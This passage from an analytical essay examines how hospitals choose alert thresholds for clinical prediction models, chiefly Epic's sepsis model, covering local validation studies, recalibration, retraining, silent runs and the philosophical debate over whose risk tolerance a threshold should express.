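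So a model with a poor AUROC at one hospital helped patients at another. Tarabichi argues that the Michigan-style tests evaluated the model alone, whereas the trial measured what it added to the work of doctors and nurses. MetroHealth also had the alert notify a pharmacist at the same time as the emergency staff, and staff both ordered antibiotics sooner and gave them sooner after ordering. The trial cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of involving the pharmacist, and it did not compare thresholds. It supports the whole arrangement, of which the threshold was one part.

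### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic's second version, released in 2022, replaced the single formula with a large set of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before it. It also allowed local fine-tuning, which updates the model's parameters using a hospital's past cases. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

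Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the model before switching it on. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own three sites, so this time the results supported the developer's figures. Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and at every threshold. With each version set to catch 60% of cases, the PPV was 7% to 14% for version 1 and 13% to 26% for version 2. That improvement required a better model, not just a different threshold for version 1.

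The researchers chose 60% to compare the sites on equal terms. The table gives the score that achieved 60% at each site. The share of encounters flagged is calculated from the published sensitivity, specificity and sepsis rates. The last column compares each site's score with Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | PPV at that score | Encounters flagged at that score | Share of cases caught at a threshold of 25 |
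|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 19% | Below 60% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | Above 60% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 8% | Above 60% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 5% | Above 60% |

If all four had adopted a threshold of 25, Michigan would have missed more cases than the table implies, and the other three would have had more false alarms. The change would probably be smallest in Oregon, where 25 is four points below the score in the table, compared with 12 points below at Emory and 11 points above at Michigan. A manager who knew only the default could not tell whether it was too high or too low for their site.

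Fine-tuning did not remove the need to choose a threshold at each site. It may have added to the spread, since updating a model's parameters can raise or lower its scores. Wong and colleagues had no results from the model without fine-tuning, so they could not tell how much of the range from 14 to 37 came from the patients and how much from the fine-tuning. A hospital that picks a threshold and then fine-tunes the model should expect to pick again. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the threshold with the highest Youden's index was 9 at Mass General Brigham, which had also trained the model on its own patients.

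The model also misses some cases at any threshold, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count result is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a result, who made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. If these patients count as misses, the threshold of 14 at Michigan caught about 42% of cases instead of 60%, and the threshold of 37 at Emory caught about 54%. Part of the difference between the hospitals depends on how fast each draws and processes blood. A hospital might find more cases by speeding up its laboratory than by lowering its threshold, although staff may well recognise sepsis without an alert in patients who arrive with it.

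The AUROCs warrant some caution. Alerts were live during the study and may have influenced who received cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the definition of sepsis. That definition also left out patients whose sepsis went untreated. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched to version 2, which makes a large distortion less likely.

### Version 2 at Tufts

Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals around Boston, tested the threshold of 25 on the version without local fine-tuning. Tuttle and colleagues analysed 31,951 hospital visits and stays from 2024, when the model was running silently, so its alerts could not affect treatment. The AUROC was 0.86. At the threshold of 25, the model flagged 62% of the 1,049 sepsis cases, with a specificity of 87.6% and a PPV of 14.5%.

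A threshold of 25 at Tufts gave roughly the same results as 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. But another hospital could not copy a threshold and expect the same results, especially after fine-tuning.

The threshold also performed differently across age groups within the network. Among patients under 34, it caught 35% of sepsis cases and flagged fewer than 1% of patients without sepsis. It caught 67% of cases among those over 69, but also flagged almost a third of those without sepsis. Using one threshold for the whole network therefore produced a higher rate of false alarms among older patients and a higher rate of missed cases among younger ones.

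### Counting patients or counting alerts

All the sensitivities and PPVs given so far for version 2 count each hospital visit or stay once. The researchers counted a case as caught if the score passed the threshold at any point before sepsis began. But each new score can trigger an alert, and the typical patient at Michigan received 93 scores, compared with 11 at MetroHealth. The alternative is to check, for each score, whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours.

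The model looks much worse when researchers count this way. At Tufts, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the PPV from 14.5% to about 4%. Counting by patient gave six false alarms for each true one, and counting by prediction gave 24. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop in AUROC, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, but the PPV was no higher than 5%. Staff would have to check or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who became septic in that time.

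Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting patients makes such models look better than they are. They had used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. An alert two days before a patient became septic therefore did not count as a false alarm, though a nurse would have had to respond to it. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave within hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them.

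Counting predictions has its own problems, because the results depend on how far ahead the researchers look. The method probably also explains part of the gap between the two studies. The Tufts researchers calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission, starting from the second, and averaged the results. The model's score therefore didn't reflect whether it could tell a new arrival from someone who had been on a ward for three days.

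The choice affects how a hospital should weigh misses against false alarms. If a nurse assesses each patient once and ignores further alerts, the alerts at Tufts were worth having as long as a miss was more than about 6 times as bad as a false alarm. If the nurse has to respond to every alert, the figure is closer to 24.

Many hospitals reduce the work by muting further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this. They found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, though the PPV remained low. But at Tufts, the same rule lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance.

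This is probably because early false alarms block later true ones. Suppose a patient's score passes 25 at 8 a.m., a nurse finds nothing wrong, and the patient becomes septic at 5 p.m. The morning alert came nine hours before the sepsis, so it counts as false under an eight-hour limit. Muting then blocks every alert until 4 p.m., including those that would have given several hours' warning.

AUROC does not normally depend on the threshold, but muting also creates an exception, because the threshold determines which alerts start a silent period and therefore which later scores anyone sees. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should test the threshold and the muting rule together. If it tests them separately, it may choose a threshold that performs well in testing because of alerts that muting would hide.

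### Local evidence and the authority to decide

Epic's 2021 defence of version 1 was weak, but its claim that each health system needs its own threshold was sound. The results from version 2 support that claim, even when the model ranks patients well and the hospital has fine-tuned it. Patel and colleagues agree that each institution should set the threshold by its net benefit for the use in question, rather than rely on Epic's general guidelines. They also advise hospitals to run a model silently before letting it affect care.

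The evidence shows that the information has to come from local patients, but not that the hospital must make the final decision. A developer with access to a hospital's records could run the same test and recommend 14 to Michigan and 37 to Emory. None of these studies compared thresholds chosen by a developer with those chosen by hospitals to see which were better for patients.

The case for local authority rests more on the choices that the test results don't settle. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to flag almost four times as large a share of its encounters as MetroHealth did. Michigan's managers could match MetroHealth's workload only by missing more patients, and they would probably need yet another threshold to match Oregon's PPV. Whoever chooses between these options should know what else the hospital's staff could do with the time they spend on false alarms.

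At the hospital where version 1 had an AUROC of only 0.54, permission to choose any threshold from 0 to 100 would have helped very little. Epic had the means to build a better model and eventually did. Until then, such a hospital needed the authority to turn the alerts off, as Michigan did in 2020.

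## Adjusting a system to a site: moving the threshold, recalibrating and retraining

A hospital that finds a system poorly suited to its patients can often adjust it instead of turning it off. Moving the threshold takes the least effort. Recalibration takes more, because it converts the scores into probabilities that match local results. Retraining changes the model itself, either by training it from scratch on local records or by fine-tuning the developer's version locally.

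| | Moving the threshold | Recalibration | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can repair | Too many alerts, or too many missed cases | Stated risks that are too high or too low | Poor ranking of patients |
| What it needs | Local scores and outcomes | Local scores and outcomes, with enough cases near the threshold | Local outcomes, the model's inputs and parameters, and people who can train it |
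| Who can do it when the model is proprietary | The deployer, if the product has a setting for it | The deployer, if it can export the scores | The developer, or the deployer with tools from the developer |

Even a deployer with the technical means may face legal limits on changing an approved medical device.

### What each adjustment can repair

A badly placed threshold can make a sound model useless. The untested threshold of 0.72 in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* had this effect on the records of heart patients in intensive care. The software scored each patient every five minutes, and only 4.4% of those scores came within 12 hours before a deterioration, so a calibrated risk of 72% was extremely rare. In one test, 621 of 160,748 scores reached the threshold, and the alerts caught only 12.9% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated, even though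 the model's ranking and calibration were intact. Staff may not notice a fault like this, because a lack of alerts could also mean that no patients are deteriorating.

Moving the threshold has limits, however. At Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group that tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which most alerts were true (a PPV above 50%).

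Recalibration helps when a stated risk of 10% does not mean 10% locally. This often happens because the disease is more or less common at the site than in the development data. If sick and healthy patients otherwise score as they did before, the correction is

local odds = stated odds × (odds of disease at the site / odds of disease in the development data),

where the odds are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. Suppose 3% of the development patients had the disease and 6% of the hospital's patients do. A stated risk of 10% then means a risk of about 19%.

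Sites usually differ in other ways too, so hospitals fit the correction to their own outcomes. Platt scaling fits two numbers, one that stretches or compresses the scores and one that shifts them all up or down. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, but needs more data. Temperature scaling can only stretch or compress the scores, so it can't correct an overall shift. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion* gives an example in which the stated risks from two neural networks were still wrong by an average of more than 33 percentage points after temperature scaling.

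None of these methods improves the ranking of patients, so recalibration cannot flag a group of patients that moving the threshold could not. If a score of 40 corresponds to a 5% risk, a threshold of 5% on the recalibrated scale flags the same patients as a threshold of 40 on the original scale. But recalibration lets the hospital calculate a threshold directly from its cost ratio, and lets a doctor read the number on the screen as the patient's estimated risk.

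Only retraining can make the model better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. With version 2, Epic allowed local training but kept control of the design by fixing the model's structure, inputs and training settings. Mass General Brigham then matched the inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. Dutta and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.90 in that study, compared with 0.77 for version 1. The gain reflects both the new design and local training, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

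Retraining does not guarantee good calibration. At Mass General Brigham, the model's scores after retraining, read as percentages, differed from the observed rate of sepsis by an average of about 5 percentage points, a large gap given that only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. The hospital group would still have needed to recalibrate the model before using its scores as probabilities.

Some models also work well at new sites without retraining. Duke University's sepsis model ranked patients well at four emergency departments run by Summa Health in Ohio, with AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960. Valan, Prakash and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* that local fine-tuning requires extra expertise, staff and computing. A hospital should therefore test the unchanged model before paying for fine-tuning.

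### Moving the threshold compared with fine-tuning

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared using a model unchanged, moving its threshold and fine-tuning it on local data at four National Health Service hospital trusts in England. Their models were small neural networks that used blood tests and vital signs to detect COVID-19 in emergency patients. The team trained a model at each trust and tested it at the other three, aiming for a sensitivity of 85%. The table gives the average results at each trust.

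| Trust | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, threshold moved | Sensitivity, fine-tuned | AUROC before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 75.7% | 80.4% | 81.4% | 0.866, 0.873 |
| Portsmouth | 67.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% | 0.869, 0.889 |
| Birmingham | 71.0% | 88.3% | 86.1% | 0.860, 0.870 |
| Bedfordshire | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.915, 0.925 |

Moving the threshold produced most of the gain in sensitivity, but it also caused more false alarms. Fine-tuning improved the model's ranking and so gave a better trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. However, it raised AUROC by at most 0.02 and required the model's structure and parameters, whereas a trust could move the threshold with only the model's output and its own test results.

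Both adjustments also needed data from local patients with COVID-19, which a hospital would not have had at the start of the pandemic. Yang and colleagues suggest that a site could begin with the unchanged model and adjust it as cases accumulate. This is a good argument for a developer's default, because somebody has to supply a threshold before there is any local evidence.

### Choosing a threshold with a silent run

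The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto builds its own models, but its method for choosing thresholds would also work for a proprietary system, because it requires only the model's scores and the outcomes. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes the steps.

The clinical team begins by agreeing on the outcome to predict and what staff will do after an alert. This discussion can reveal that a target is useless. One project planned to predict which heart patients would die or receive a transplant, but the team realised that every transplant patient had already been on a waiting list. Doctors would have learned nothing new from a predicted transplant, so the team changed the outcome to death or joining the list.

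The clinicians then compare thresholds using results from past records. The hospital's example is a hypothetical model that predicts death, tested on ten months of records with 205 true cases.

| How the threshold was chosen | Threshold | Alerts a month | True cases found | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for two alerts per true case | 0.586 | 7 | 39 | 54% | 19% |
| Highest Youden's index | 0.192 | 49 | 154 | 31% | 75% |
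| Aim for three alerts per true case | 0.182 | 52 | 162 | 31% | 79% |

If every alert leads to a consultation with a palliative care specialist, and specialists are scarce, the team might choose seven alerts a month and accept missing most cases. If the patient's usual doctors check each alert first, 49 a month may be manageable. That arrangement saves specialists' time but takes more of the other doctors' time, so both groups should take part in the decision.

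Once the clinicians have chosen a threshold, the hospital starts a silent run, in which the model runs on current patients but staff don't see its alerts. The run has to last longer if the outcome is rare or the model predicts far ahead. It can reveal problems that a test on old records would miss. For example, a nurse may measure a patient's blood pressure at 9:00 and enter it at 9:40. A test that uses the time of measurement gives the model that reading 40 minutes before it would have been available in practice. The hospital turns on the alerts only once the clinical team is satisfied with the results.

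A table of thresholds should also include the warning time. At Summa Health's largest emergency department, a threshold of 0.1 would have caught almost every sepsis case an average of 7.1 hours early, but with 147 alerts a day and a PPV of 2.1%. A threshold of 0.6 would have caught 84% of cases with a PPV of 20%, but the average warning time would have fallen to 4.2 hours. Valan and colleagues give 29 alerts a day for that setting, yet elsewhere in the paper they give seven a day for the same department and PPV. A manager planning a nurse's shift would need the correct count, which a silent run would provide. Valan and colleagues recommend settling the threshold after such a run, with front-line clinicians checking whether the flagged patients were worth reviewing.

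### Extra false alarms for each extra case

Mass General Brigham ran its locally trained sepsis model silently in nine hospitals for 168 days in 2024. The 198,494 encounters included 5,832 with sepsis, or about 35 a day. At a threshold of 9, which had the highest Youden's index, the model caught 82.4% of the sepsis cases and flagged 19.3% of the patients without sepsis. Dutta and colleagues also report a positive predictive value of 20% at a sensitivity of 60%, which would require a higher threshold. These figures are enough to calculate the daily workload across the nine hospitals, if each encounter is counted once regardless of how many alerts it triggers.

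| | Threshold of 9 | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 60% |
| PPV | 11.4% | 20% |
| Encounters flagged a day | 250 | 104 |
| Sepsis cases caught a day | 28.6 | 20.8 |
| Sepsis cases missed a day | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| False alarms a day | 221 | 83 |
| False alarms per case caught | 7.7 | 4.0 |

The last row can mislead someone choosing between the two thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 9 catches 7.8 more cases a day and adds 138 false alarms, or about 18 for each extra case. That is too many if the doctors think a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The last row shows only 7.7 false alarms per case at a threshold of 9 because it counts every case caught, including the majority that the higher threshold would also catch.

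Net benefit gives the same answer. When ten false alarms cancel out one case caught, the threshold of 9 has a net benefit of 28.6 − 22.1 = 6.5 cases a day, and the higher threshold has a net benefit of 20.8 − 8.3 = 12.5. If the doctors instead thought a miss was 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold of 9 would be better, with 19.8 cases a day against 17.5. The two thresholds are equal when a miss is about 18 times as bad. Youden's index favoured 9 because, with sepsis in 2.9% of encounters, it weights a miss 33 times as heavily as a false alarm.

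The best threshold also depends on which patients the hospital counts. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the threshold with the highest Youden's index was 18 instead of 9. It flagged 35.7% of these patients and caught 69.4% of their sepsis cases, with a PPV of 19.5%. A hospital could use 18 on its wards, but not when patients arrive at the emergency department, because nobody yet knows who will be admitted.

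### How the definition of sepsis changes the results

The workload figures are all based on Sepsis-3, the definition Mass General Brigham used to train the model. Dutta and colleagues tested the same model on the same patients with two other definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and building models | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
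| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

SEP-1 gives the best AUROC but a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, mainly because it counts fewer than half as many cases. The SEP-1 PPV must come from a threshold above 9, because at 9 the model flagged about 42,000 encounters, and its PPV could not have exceeded 5.6% even if it had caught every SEP-1 case. At a threshold of 9, a hospital using SEP-1 would count at least 17 false alarms per case, while one using Sepsis-3 would count about eight from the same alerts.

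The definition of sepsis also affects how much harm a miss does. The Adult Sepsis Event requires sustained antibiotic treatment, while Sepsis-3 accepts looser evidence of infection and so probably includes more patients without an infection. Missing one of these patients does less harm. Doctors who set a cost ratio need to know which patients it covers, because one chosen with severe sepsis in mind may be too high for Sepsis-3.

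A hospital must also decide when an alert comes too late to be useful. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Keeping only the scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower it. If doctors at a hospital order lactate early, the model may add less there than its overall AUROC suggests.

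### Local thresholds for chest X-rays

Experts rarely have time to read thousands of X-rays to set a threshold. In a Munich study of a system not yet on the market, Rudolph and colleagues reduced this work by estimating sensitivity from 563 X-rays that six radiologists had read and counting alerts on 15,786 routine X-rays that needed no extra reading. A developer could supply the expert-read images and let each hospital count alerts on its own X-rays. The method assumes that the system's sensitivity is the same in both sets, which a hospital would have to check on a sample.

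The Munich team ran that check on 200 outpatient X-rays, 47 of which showed fluid around the lungs. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Threshold | Cases found (of 47) | False alarms (of 153) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.145 (developer's default) | 22 | 3 |
| 0.033 (optimised for inpatients) | 30 | 18 |
| 0.009 (optimised for outpatients) | 41 | 47 |

With the outpatient threshold, the system found almost twice as many cases as with the default, but accuracy, the share of X-rays classified correctly, fell from 86.0% to 73.5%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Lowering the threshold from the default to 0.033 added about two false alarms for each extra case found, and lowering it further to 0.009 added fewer than three. Anyone who thinks missing fluid is at least three times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the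 lowest threshold, provided radiologists can handle alerts on 44% of outpatient X-rays.

The rule that produced the optimised thresholds contains its own value judgement. Rudolph and colleagues lowered each threshold until one more percentage point of sensitivity would add more than one percentage point to the share of X-rays flagged. That share is a weighted average of the shares of sick and healthy people flagged. Sensitivity is the share of sick people flagged, so if the average rises as fast as sensitivity, the share of healthy people flagged must be rising equally fast. Youden's index peaks at the same point. The rule therefore gives a miss more weight relative to a false alarm when the condition is rarer, at least if both sets of X-rays come from similar patients. At the prevalence in Munich, the rule implies that a miss is about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm for fluid in outpatients,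 1.2 times for fluid in inpatients and 11.5 times for nodules in outpatients.

No radiologist chose those ratios. The team meant the rule to set an upper limit on the system's sensitivity, and it is easier to defend for that purpose than as a way to find the best threshold. For possible pneumonia in outpatients, the rule led to alerts on 69.9% of X-rays.

### How many local cases a threshold needs

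A threshold chosen from a few patients can be badly wrong. The Bedfordshire trust used 30 infected patients to set a threshold with 85% sensitivity. Such a threshold has to fall near the 26th-highest score among them, so one or two unusual patients can move it a long way. The trust then had only 29 infected patients to test it on, and the 95% confidence intervals for its sensitivity stretched from 69% to 100%. In Munich, collapsed lungs appeared in about five of the 200 outpatient X-rays, too few to tell whether a lower threshold helped.

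Collecting more scores from the same patients does not make up for having too few patients. Debeaupuis (2025), in *Hierarchical biomarker thresholding*, shows mathematically that the limit on the error from a small sample shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, however many scores each one contributes, so halving it takes four times as many patients. In *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion*, which used 435,307 scores from 5,049 patients, the confidence intervals became nearly four times as wide when the analysis treated patients rather than scores as the independent units.

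Debeaupuis recommends drawing many random samples from the hospital's patients, choosing a threshold from each and seeing how much the thresholds vary. If they vary widely, the hospital should favour a threshold that can change slightly with little effect on the total cost of errors. It should also test the chosen threshold on patients whose data were not used to choose it, because a threshold usually looks better on the cases it was chosen from. The work is theoretical, and a threshold that is stable at one hospital may not suit another.

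Retraining is more likely to fit noise in the local data because it adjusts many parameters instead of one. Yang and colleagues warn that a neural network can also lose what it learned elsewhere if the new patients are very different. Small gains may just reflect random variation between training runs. In *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion*, retraining the same neural networks on the same data changed their AUROC by up to 0.008, more than the 0.007 that fine-tuning added at Oxford.

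A hospital needs roughly 250 true cases to estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points either way. Mass General Brigham as a whole saw that many sepsis cases in a week. Its two smallest hospitals had 102 between them in 168 days, so each would need more than two years to reach 250. Even a margin of ten percentage points would take each of them almost seven months.

A small hospital therefore has to choose between a noisy threshold based on its own data and a steadier one from elsewhere that may fit badly. When Yang and colleagues tried the other trusts' unchanged models at Portsmouth, thresholds meant to catch 85% of cases caught an average of 67%. A reasonable compromise is to start with a threshold from similar hospitals and move it only when local results clearly justify a change. The developer is often the only party with results from enough similar hospitals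 to suggest a starting threshold.

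## Deciding whose risk tolerance the threshold should express

A hospital can use local records to work out how many cases it will miss at each threshold. To choose a threshold, someone must also decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case, and whether to accept slightly higher average losses to avoid a rare disaster. Those choices depend on risk tolerance, which is how much chance of a given harm someone will accept for a given benefit. Every threshold expresses somebody's risk tolerance, whether the developer's, the managers', the clinicians' or the patient's.

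### Verdicts and scores

Philosophers of science had a similar dispute in the 1950s over whether scientists can do their work without making ethical judgements. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they cannot. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

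Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and that the people who have to act can then decide what to do. Suppose tests on a sample make it very likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability may be high enough to vaccinate pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, and the scientist cannot tell from it who will receive the vaccine.

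A developer that ships verdicts is in the position Rudner described, because it has already decided how much evidence is enough. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, give the example of software that reads mammograms and displays "recall recommended" whenever the probability of cancer is above 70%. A developer that ships the probability itself follows Jeffrey's advice, which makes sense when customers will use the same number for different purposes. Epic's sepsis alerts, for example, might go to a rapid response team or to a nurse with a full ward.

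If the developer ships only a score, someone at the hospital has to decide whether it warrants an alert. An alert either appears or doesn't, just as, in Jeffrey's example, a skater who is fairly sure the ice will hold can't fall in only part way.

### Value judgements inside the score

Rudner had answered Jeffrey's objection in advance. To report that a probability is 12%, a scientist has to accept the hypothesis that it is 12%, and so has to judge whether the evidence for that number is good enough. Giving a range doesn't avoid the problem, because the scientist still has to decide how sure to be that the range contains the true value.

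For AI systems, this objection is weaker than it sounds. A hospital with enough records can check whether a stated probability of 12% is right and recalibrate the score if it isn't, so it does not have to rely on the developer's judgement. But recalibration can't undo the choice of what to predict. At Mass General Brigham, the definition used to train the model counted more than twice as many sepsis cases as the one used for quality reporting. A developer that trains on the broader definition has decided that the additional patients are worth looking for, and a hospital that disagrees can't fully reverse that decision by moving the threshold.

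The problem takes another form in language models, because people rate their answers during training. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports Isaac Kohane's argument that this feedback affects whose perspective a medical system puts first, and can amplify the values of physicians, hospital administrators or insurers. If such a model gives advice in words, the hospital may have no score to apply its own threshold to.

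Rudner thought scientists should respond by stating their value judgements precisely. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a recent paper, proposes that AI developers do something similar with a "Values In the Model" label, which would report how a clinical tool responds to test cases where the right answer depends on values. The label might show that a tool's choices match those of most insurers but not most patients. Disclosing the cost ratio behind a sepsis score's default threshold would serve much the same purpose. A hospital could then see whose values the tool reflects, but it would still have to decide whose to adopt.

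### The patient's own values

Jeffrey left the decision to whoever acts on the probability. In a hospital, that person could be a manager, a doctor or the patient. Birch and colleagues argue that the decision should reflect the patient's values. Their argument, which uses breast cancer screening as its example, has four premises.

1. The software produces a probability of cancer, and someone has to choose the probability at which to recall a woman for further tests, typically a biopsy.
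2. Choosing that threshold means weighing unnecessary biopsies against missed cancers, which is a value judgement.
3. Patients differ in how they weigh those errors and in their attitudes to risk.
4. Decisions about a patient's care should reflect that patient's values, out of respect for her autonomy.

It follows that a developer should not impose one threshold on everyone, however accurate the software is.

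The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is plausible, since even clinicians disagree widely about when advanced ovarian surgery is justified, but Birch and colleagues offer little direct evidence about patients. Most respondents to their survey of US patient-advocacy groups disliked the idea of a doctor or an algorithm handling uncertainty without considering their values. This suggests that patients want a say, but not that they would choose different thresholds. People who join advocacy groups may also hold stronger views than other patients.

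Birch and colleagues support two ways of using a patient's values. A clinician can see the probability and apply the patient's risk profile, or the software can apply the profile and let the clinician overrule it. They object to giving clinicians a probability without any information about the patient's values, so a developer that supplies just a score has done only part of what they ask. They also object to removing the clinician, even if the software uses the patient's profile, because most survey respondents accepted AI only alongside a human reader.

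The profile would come from a questionnaire like those financial firms give investors. It might ask whether the patient would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour or a missed cancer. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) suggests that the threshold might be 90% for a patient who wants to avoid treatment and lower for one who fears a missed cancer.

A threshold of 90% implies that an unnecessary procedure is nine times as bad as a missed cancer. Many people who dislike surgery would probably reject that ratio if a doctor explained it to them. The figure is only an illustration, but whoever converts questionnaire answers into thresholds could easily make such a mistake. The conversion also involves its own value judgements.

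Attitudes to risk are also hard to measure. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) conclude that people's choices between hypothetical gambles are a poor guide, because those choices depend too much on the size of the stakes and the context. They consider people's descriptions of their general attitude more reliable. Birch and colleagues expect the wording of questions to influence answers too, and note that many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, in which doctors find and treat a disease that would never have caused harm.

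### When nobody can ask the patient

A woman can fill in a questionnaire before a mammogram, but a sepsis alert has to appear before anyone knows there is a decision to discuss, and by then the patient may be too ill to answer. The hospital could ask on admission, but many patients with sepsis arrive through the emergency department. Birch and colleagues accept that software needs a "sensible default" for patients who have no preference or don't want to state one, and with sepsis alerts that default would apply to almost everyone.

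The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed that when we decide for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule gives too little weight to depriving someone of a chance at a good outcome. It is also unclear which medical threshold counts as cautious. A low threshold makes a missed cancer less likely but needless surgery more likely, and patients differ in which they fear more.

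The argument from autonomy is weaker for alerts. An unnecessary biopsy mainly harms the woman who has it, but a false sepsis alarm mainly takes a nurse's time away from other patients. In the earlier example, hospital staff could see only 50 patients a day, and everyone they saw had a risk of at least 10%. If a patient with a 6% risk could get a review by asking for a lower threshold, someone at greater risk would go without one.

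Patients have the strongest claim to set the threshold when they alone bear the consequences of both kinds of error, as in a decision about surgery. When patients share staff, one person's threshold affects everyone else's care, so the hospital needs a common rule. In other settings the affected person has no say, as when a police face search falsely matches someone.

### One cautious user or 100,000 cases

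Two people can agree on how bad each error is and still want different thresholds, because one is more cautious. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whose caution an AI system should adopt, and calls this the moral proxy problem. The system might act for what she calls a low-level agent, someone who would otherwise have made the individual decision, such as a driver or a local health authority. Or it might act for a high-level agent, such as a developer or a regulator, who controls many copies of the system.

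In Thoma's main example, a rescue centre can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average. Many people would still choose the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. But suppose a designer has to decide 100 such cases at once. Always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 people the cautious policy would save. The designer would find the cautious policy hard to defend.

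The same conflict arises with escalation. Suppose a review takes one hour, and accepting the software's answer without one carries a 1% chance of an error that would lose the user 80 hours. The expected loss from skipping the review is 0.8 hours, which is less than the hour a review takes. The earlier formula gives a confidence threshold of 1 − 1/80, or 98.75%, and the software is 99% confident, so it would not escalate. A cautious user might still prefer to spend the hour to rule out losing 80, and would therefore want a threshold above 99%.

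The table compares the two policies for different numbers of cases, assuming that errors are independent.

| Cases | Cost of escalating all | Average cost of escalating none | Chance that escalating none costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 0.8 hours | 1% |
| 100 | 100 hours | 80 hours | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 hours | 800 hours | 21% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 hours | 8,000 hours | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 hours | 80,000 hours | Less than one in a trillion |

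With 100 cases, two errors are enough for escalating everything to take less time than escalating none, so caution is still understandable. With 100,000 cases, the hours lost by escalating none will almost always be within about 5,000 of their average, and escalating everything wastes around 20,000 hours.

A developer with 100,000 users could use this calculation to justify overruling a cautious user, but a large hospital could make the same calculation for itself. Tufts Medicine's sepsis test alone covered more than 30,000 cases, and the chance of losing out falls below 1% at 10,000. Thoma notes that even a low-level agent may have reason to stop being cautious about decisions it faces very often. The number of cases therefore gives the developer no special authority over a large hospital, although it might over a small clinic or an individual.

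The number of cases also doesn't determine how long an error takes to fix. If fixing one takes 120 hours at one hospital, not escalating there takes an expected 1.2 hours per case, and reviews take less time on average however many cases there are. The developer's calculation is only as accurate as its information about how long errors and reviews take at each site.

The totals also don't show how the gains and losses are distributed. If 100,000 people have one case each and nobody escalates, about 99,000 of them save an hour and about 1,000 lose 79 hours. If the developer compensated those 1,000, cautious users would have little reason to object, but nobody can compensate a patient who dies of untreated sepsis.

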